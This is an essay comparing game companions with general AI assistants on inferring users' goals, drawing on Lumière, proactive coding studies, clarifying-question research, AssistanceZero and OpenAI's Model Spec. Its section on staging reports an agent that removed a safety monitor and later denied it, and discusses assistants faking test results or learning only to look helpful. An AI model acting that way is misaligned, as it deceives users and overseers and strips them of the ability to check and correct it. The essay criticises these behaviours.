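A general assistant is an AI system that helps users with open-ended tasks, such as writing, coding or research. Its basic problem is the same as a game companion's. It can have a complete record of what the user typed and still misjudge what the user is trying to achieve.

Companion design suggests that an assistant should wait for lasting evidence before changing course, prefer help that is easy to undo, and ask when a wrong guess would do a lot of harm. It also suggests letting users request help, making it easy for them to say what they want, and measuring interruptions. Microsoft tried several of these ideas in office software in the 1990s.

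### What Microsoft left out of the Office Assistant

The Office Assistant was an animated character that came with Office 97, best known as Clippy, a paperclip that offered unsolicited help. *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes it as offering help based on inferences from what users did in their documents. Microsoft's researchers had planned something like that, but the company released only part of it.

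The research project behind it, Lumière, began in 1993. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) first tested whether people could infer what users wanted by watching their screens. Experts in a separate room watched people use Excel and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could work out what users wanted, but they were usually unsure and sometimes needed a while.

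Bad advice did a lot of harm because users took it seriously. When users tried the features it mentioned, the experts took this as a sign that their guess was right and gave more of the same advice. A game companion could make the same mistake if it treats a player's following it as evidence of where the player wanted to go. With practice, the experts gave advice less readily, broke it into small steps and began it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

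The team then built a prototype for Excel. It looked for signs such as searching menus, undoing an action or pausing after a burst of activity, and gave older actions less weight. From these it calculated the probability of each of about 40 problems and, separately, the probability that the user wanted help at that moment. A small window appeared when the second probability passed a threshold the user had set. In one example, it appeared after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

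The window included a slider that let the user choose to be bothered less or more. If the user ignored the window, it displayed an apology and disappeared. The program then applied a form of hysteresis by not offering help again until the most likely topics had changed.

| | Lumière prototype | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Range | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands of goals in each program |
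| Record of the user's skills | Yes | No |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns over time | A few simple, recent actions |
| User's typed question | Combined with the evidence from actions | Analysed separately |
| What triggered unrequested help | The probability that the user wanted help | Simple rules |

In the released version, the Bayesian inference ran only when the user asked for help. Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* describes a user who chooses Print, cancels and chooses Print again. If they then click on the character, it should suggest help with printing. As with Atreus's button in *God of War*, the user picks the moment and the program only has to infer the subject.

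A separate set of rules made the character pop up with tips. Horvitz writes in *Lumiere Project* that his team worried when it heard of this plan because it expected the tips to distract people.

Clippy's reputation is poor evidence against inferring users' goals, because Clippy didn't use that inference to decide when to interrupt. Its reputation also isn't evidence that Lumière would have done better. Horvitz had a stake in the project, and neither account reports a test comparing the prototype's timing with that of the simple rules.

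### Choosing the moment

Language models have made it much easier to produce relevant suggestions, so researchers have again tried building assistants that offer help without being asked, often for programmers. A programmer's code, error messages and earlier questions are all in one place, which gives the assistant plenty of evidence about what the programmer wants.

Chen's team had 65 students program for 40 minutes, half of it with an ordinary chat assistant and half with one that also made suggestions without being asked. Each student used one of three versions of the second assistant. The two calmer versions waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between rounds of suggestions. One of them could also preview a suggestion in the student's code. The "persistent" version waited only five seconds between rounds and showed five suggestions instead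 of three.

| Version | Increase in tests the code passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, with preview | 12% | 80% |
| Calm, without preview | 18% | 90% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

The persistent version improved students' code about as much as the calm one with previews, but fewer than half preferred it to ordinary chat, and some called it distracting. A team that measured only the code would have missed this, so the lesson about measuring interruptions applies well here.

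The benefit of unrequested help is less certain. The ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the students' code, and one student called it "pretty useless" because it lacked context. Some of the improvement may have come from letting the assistant see the code rather than from offering help unasked. The persistent version also lacked some of the instructions given to the other two, so its suggestions may have been worse as well as more frequent.

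*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 professional developers who used a similar feature in their own work for five days. The feature offered help after three kinds of event.

| Event | Offers | Share that developers opened |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gave the AI a vague request | 35 | 46% |
| The developer declined an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% |
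| The developer committed a change (saved a finished piece of work) | 155 | 52% |

Developers who decline an AI's edit often don't want another offer of help, even though the AI has just failed to help them. They actively dismissed 62 per cent of the offers that followed a declined edit, and one developer said the offers felt like advertising. A person who declines an edit may already know what to do instead. A commit is a clearer signal, because the developer has finished something and may be ready to review it.

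In *Uncharted 4*, a companion waits until the player has climbed far enough. An assistant may do better to wait for a clear sign that a task has ended than to simply wait longer, though neither study compared the two directly.

The share of offers that developers open is also an imperfect measure. Lumière's users readily followed bad advice, and in Kuo's survey only 27 per cent of developers rated the suggestions reliable. The feature that made the 229 offers ran on 18 machines at first and 8 by the fifth day, so a few enthusiasts could have accounted for much of the result.

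Developers accepted or copied a suggestion after 45 seconds on average when the assistant started the conversation, and after 101 seconds when they started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand. It could also mean that developers ask for help with harder problems.

### Requests, small changes and cheap ways to state a goal

Letting users request help can supplement unrequested help as well as replace it. Chen's assistants made suggestions unprompted but also had a button for requesting them. Students pressed it an average of 2.9 times with the calm version that had previews and 1.7 times with the one that didn't.

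Kuo's developers disagreed about how much control they wanted. One preferred a keyboard shortcut or a command, while another wanted the assistant to move a failed request into the chat without asking. No single setting would suit both, which is a reason to offer something like Lumière's slider.

The evidence for making help easy to undo comes mostly from what people said. When Kuo's team tried an early version with seven developers, the developers preferred several small changes to one large one. One explained that accepting everything at once felt too risky. They also wanted to inspect each change before it went into their code. Small changes let a developer keep the good parts of a partly wrong answer, though they don't make the assistant's guesses better.

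However, previews didn't clearly improve results. In Chen's study, students did best with the version that had no previews. The researchers suspect that their display wasn't ideal for checking the changes.

Users of a chat assistant can already state a goal in ordinary words, but writing a good request takes effort. Several of Chen's students found it easier to click a roughly correct suggestion than to type exactly what they wanted to know. *Republic Commando* similarly displays an order for the player to confirm. Another student wanted to enter the task description once and have the assistant use it from then on, because some suggestions didn't quite fit the problem.

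### When a language model should ask

Questions should be more useful to a chat assistant than to a companion in a gunfight, where a player who stops to read one may get shot. POMCoP could calculate when a question was worth asking, but language models often get this wrong.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested models in situations taken from the middle of a task. The researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" and let the model either act or ask a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81 per cent of its responses in a simulated household, 37 per cent in a simulated science laboratory and 95 per cent in a simulated online shop. A person given the same description would probably ask what the task was. Earlier moves may have hinted at the goal, although the researchers checked for such leaks.

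Telling a model to ask isn't enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The three researchers treat knowing when to ask and knowing how to ask as separate skills, and reward each one in training. For how to ask, they measure how much the user's reply helps a fixed model find the right answer:

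value of the reply = log(probability of the right answer with the reply) − log(probability of the right answer without it)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.2 before the user replies to a clarifying question and 0.8 after. The question's value is log(0.8/0.2), or log 4, which is about 1.4 using natural logarithms. If the question is so vague that the reply leaves the probability at 0.2, its value is zero. A different reward depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the model doesn't learn to ask every time.

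Models can ask too much or too little. In *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials where it asked any. Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31 per cent of theirs. Across all the models, agents asked too little 26 per cent of the time overall and 48 per cent of the time when the task failed, though hard tasks may cause both poor questions and failure. Newer models have since replaced these, but the results show why one number can't describe how well an assistant asks questions.

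The agent trained in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 86 per cent of vague instructions, and it chose correctly between asking and answering on 84 per cent of all instructions, vague and clear. An agent that always asked would score 100 per cent on the first measure but, if half the instructions were clear, only 50 per cent on the second. A companion's false alarms should be counted as well as its misses for the same reason.

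The value of asking also depends on what information is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how much agents would gain if they received the information they requested. When the user had left the goal unclear, the share of tasks completed rose by 15.4 percentage points. When the user had left out a constraint or stated it vaguely, such as a limit on what the agent may change, completion rose by only 1.2 points and compliance with the constraints by 4.5. Asking therefore seems much more useful for finding out what a user wants done than for preventing an agent from breaking rules the user didn't spell out.

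In the same tests, how often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than between models (3.9). A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions. Developers can therefore probably change how often an assistant asks questions without training a new model, much as a game designer can adjust a hint timer.

Even a good question is useless if the user can't answer it, a problem that *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies in software tasks. Somebody who reports a fault in an app may not know which part of the program to change. In the earlier example with three possible targets, asking was worth 9 points if the user answered clearly, and guessing was worth 0. If the user can answer only half the time, asking is worth ½ × 9 − ½ × 1 = 4 points. That is still better than guessing, but asking a harder question could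 be worse.

An assistant can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that write research reports, distinguishes this from asking the user and from failing to notice missing information. Suppose a user asks for a comparison of "the best heat pumps" without naming a country. If the agent begins by saying it has assumed Britain, the user can correct it with one word. The sequel to *Black & White* used thought bubbles in the same way. Stating an assumption works less well if the report takes hours to produce, or if the agent has already acted on the assumption, for example by ordering a heat pump.

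### AssistanceZero: building a house without seeing the plan

Goal recognition in the earlier research games chose from short lists of possible goals, such as three ghosts or eight recipes. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the block-building game *Minecraft*. Only the person can see the house plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities.

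The person and the assistant share a score. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1. If a block has a probability *p* of being right, placing it is worth:

*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

The assistant should therefore act only when *p* is above one half. A standard learning method placed mostly wrong blocks at first, so it learned that building lost points and ended up building almost nothing.

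AssistanceZero separates guessing the person's plan from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which kind of block the person wants at each place in the grid and what the person will do next. The program uses these predictions to search through possible futures, as a chess program does. When it helped a simulated builder with new houses, it did 27 per cent of the building and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search switched off after training, which suggests that a game could use this kind of goal recognition without a slow planner.

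Simulated builders that chose nearly perfect moves were poor models of real people, and assistants trained with them did worst. The best assistants were trained with builders that combined planning with imitation of recordings of five people. Macindoe's sidekick also had trouble when it overestimated its human partner.

Laidlaw's team then tested the assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times, once for practice and then once under each of four conditions, in varying order. They weren't told which assistant they had.

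| Partner | Average rating for helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained to imitate a human helper | 1.7 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 |
| Expert human helper | 4.0 |

In the fourth condition, people built alone and needed significantly more actions than with AssistanceZero. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. This supports the lessons about undoing help and about stating goals with little effort. It also shows that they can work together, because a mistake that is easy to correct gives the person an easy way to explain what they want.

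Each participant had a fixed plan, though, whereas someone writing an essay may not know what they want until they see a draft. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to apply the method to chat assistants but haven't tried it yet. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Common training methods discourage questions because they reward single replies, but this one would reward a question that led to a better result several messages later. The team's results suggest that simulating the user would be the difficult part, because a language model might describe its task more clearly than most people would.

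### How OpenAI describes the problem

Developers now describe inferring intent as a central part of an assistant's job. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

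The Spec treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value, so it gives more weight to what users say than to what a model infers. Games do the same when they let the player give an order. Other evidence still counts, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new part of the Spec on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer.

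*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the Spec on two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases the user didn't anticipate, but one that "privately decides" what the user really wants takes the decision away from them. In the Spec's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

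Game companions rarely have to predict what a player would want after more thought. In *The Last of Us Part II*, Dina only needs to know whether the player wants a guard dead now. An assistant that tries to predict what users would want on reflection has even less evidence to use, since users may never do the thinking that would show whether the prediction was right.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave and isn't evidence that they do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases.

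### Goals nobody foresaw

Level designers choose where the player has to go and control everything on the way, including whether a guard notices Ellie. An assistant's developers can't list all its users' goals, and they can't make a customer ignore an email the assistant shouldn't have sent.

AssistanceZero is the best counterexample to the point about goals, because nobody listed its 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans one by one. But the researchers did restrict the plans to small houses made of ten types of block (counting air), and they drew the training and test houses from the same collection. If a player wanted to dig a maze, the assistant might keep trying to turn it into a house.

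Leaving room for "something else" would help. Suppose an assistant gives a 50 per cent probability to the user writing a report, 40 per cent to a presentation and 10 per cent to something else. The user then does something that has a probability of 0.02 under either of the named goals and 0.2 under something else. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02) = 0.02 ÷ 0.038 ≈ 0.53

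"Something else" is now the most likely explanation, so the assistant should ask. Without that option, it would still assign a 56 per cent probability to the user writing a report. It is hard to estimate how likely each action is under a goal that nobody has described. Assistants have one advantage over Dina here because users can describe an unusual goal in words.

Developers can also recreate some of the designer's control. An assistant can work on a copy of the files, or draft an email for the user to send. This doesn't improve the assistant's guesses, but it makes the wrong ones harmless, just as Ellie's mistakes are harmless because the guards can't see her.

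### Mistakes that can't be undone

Players can usually reload a saved game after a companion's mistake, but an assistant might delete the only copy of a file, send a private document to the wrong person or buy a nonrefundable ticket.

Horvitz's threshold for acting was 60 per cent with the values used earlier for a spoken hint. If a wrong action loses 200 points instead of 6, the assistant needs to be about 98 per cent sure before it acts. An assistant that has learned from work where mistakes are easily corrected could therefore act with far too little certainty when it handles a bank account.

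The difference is arguably smaller than it looks. A companion can't take back the solution to a puzzle, while most edits to a document are easy to reverse. If so, the lesson from games still applies, but to individual actions rather than whole products. An assistant could edit a draft freely and ask before sending it. Fern's cooking assistant, which could fetch ingredients but not pour them, worked under a similar limit.

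This works only if somebody notices the mistake. A player sees at once that a companion is blocking the door. But if an assistant puts a wrong figure on page 30 of a report, the user could easily correct it but may never find it, and may base a decision on it. An undo button doesn't help with that, so the assistant also has to make its work easy to check.

### Staging that would mislead a user

Ellie fires at enemies who don't exist, and Elizabeth teleports when the player isn't looking. Players enjoy the result and rarely lose anything by believing it. An assistant that used the same trick might report that it had tested a program when it had only made up convincing test results, and the user might then release the program.

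Constantin mentions a case that supports this comparison. A week before the new Spec, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had removed a safety monitor and later claimed it hadn't. Common training methods can also encourage such behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people who rate an assistant's answers can be fooled into rewarding unhelpful ones. The assistant may then learn only to look helpful, which is often enough for a game character but not for a general assistant.

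All software hides things, and users don't want to read about every step an assistant takes. This only partly defends staging, because leaving out a detail is different from giving a false account of it. A useful test is whether the user would act differently if they knew the truth. Most people would want to know that an assistant had skipped the tests, but few would care that it had searched its notes twice before answering.

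Games provide some support for this test, since even in entertainment, staging becomes a problem once people rely on it. Naughty Dog removed its allies' fake damage in *The Last of Us Part II* so that players could plan around what the allies did.

### Doing the task or having it done

Players buy a game to play it, so a companion that wins every fight takes away what they paid for. But someone who asks an assistant to reformat 300 references probably never wants to think about them again, so it would make no sense to weaken the assistant the way Naughty Dog weakened Ellie.

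In the *Minecraft* study, Laidlaw's team counted fewer human actions as a success, which is reasonable when people have to copy an assigned house. But people building their own house for fun might think an assistant that places a quarter of the blocks leaves them less of the game to play.

But users don't always want to hand over the whole task. One of Chen's students didn't want constant suggestions, worrying that programmers who relied on them wouldn't understand their own code. A student learning to program may want a hint where an employee with a deadline wants the finished code, even if both type the same request. Human agency is one of the five values in OpenAI's Spec, and Newsroom America summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

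People may also want to keep the decisions while handing over the work. A user might be happy for an assistant to write a letter of resignation but not to decide whether to resign, just as the player in *God of War* leaves the shooting to Atreus but chooses when he shoots. Assistants, like game companions, need to fit the part of a task that a person wants to keep. A game's designer usually knows that players want to keep the fighting and the puzzles, but an assistant has to learn this from each user, and the answer may change from one request to the next.
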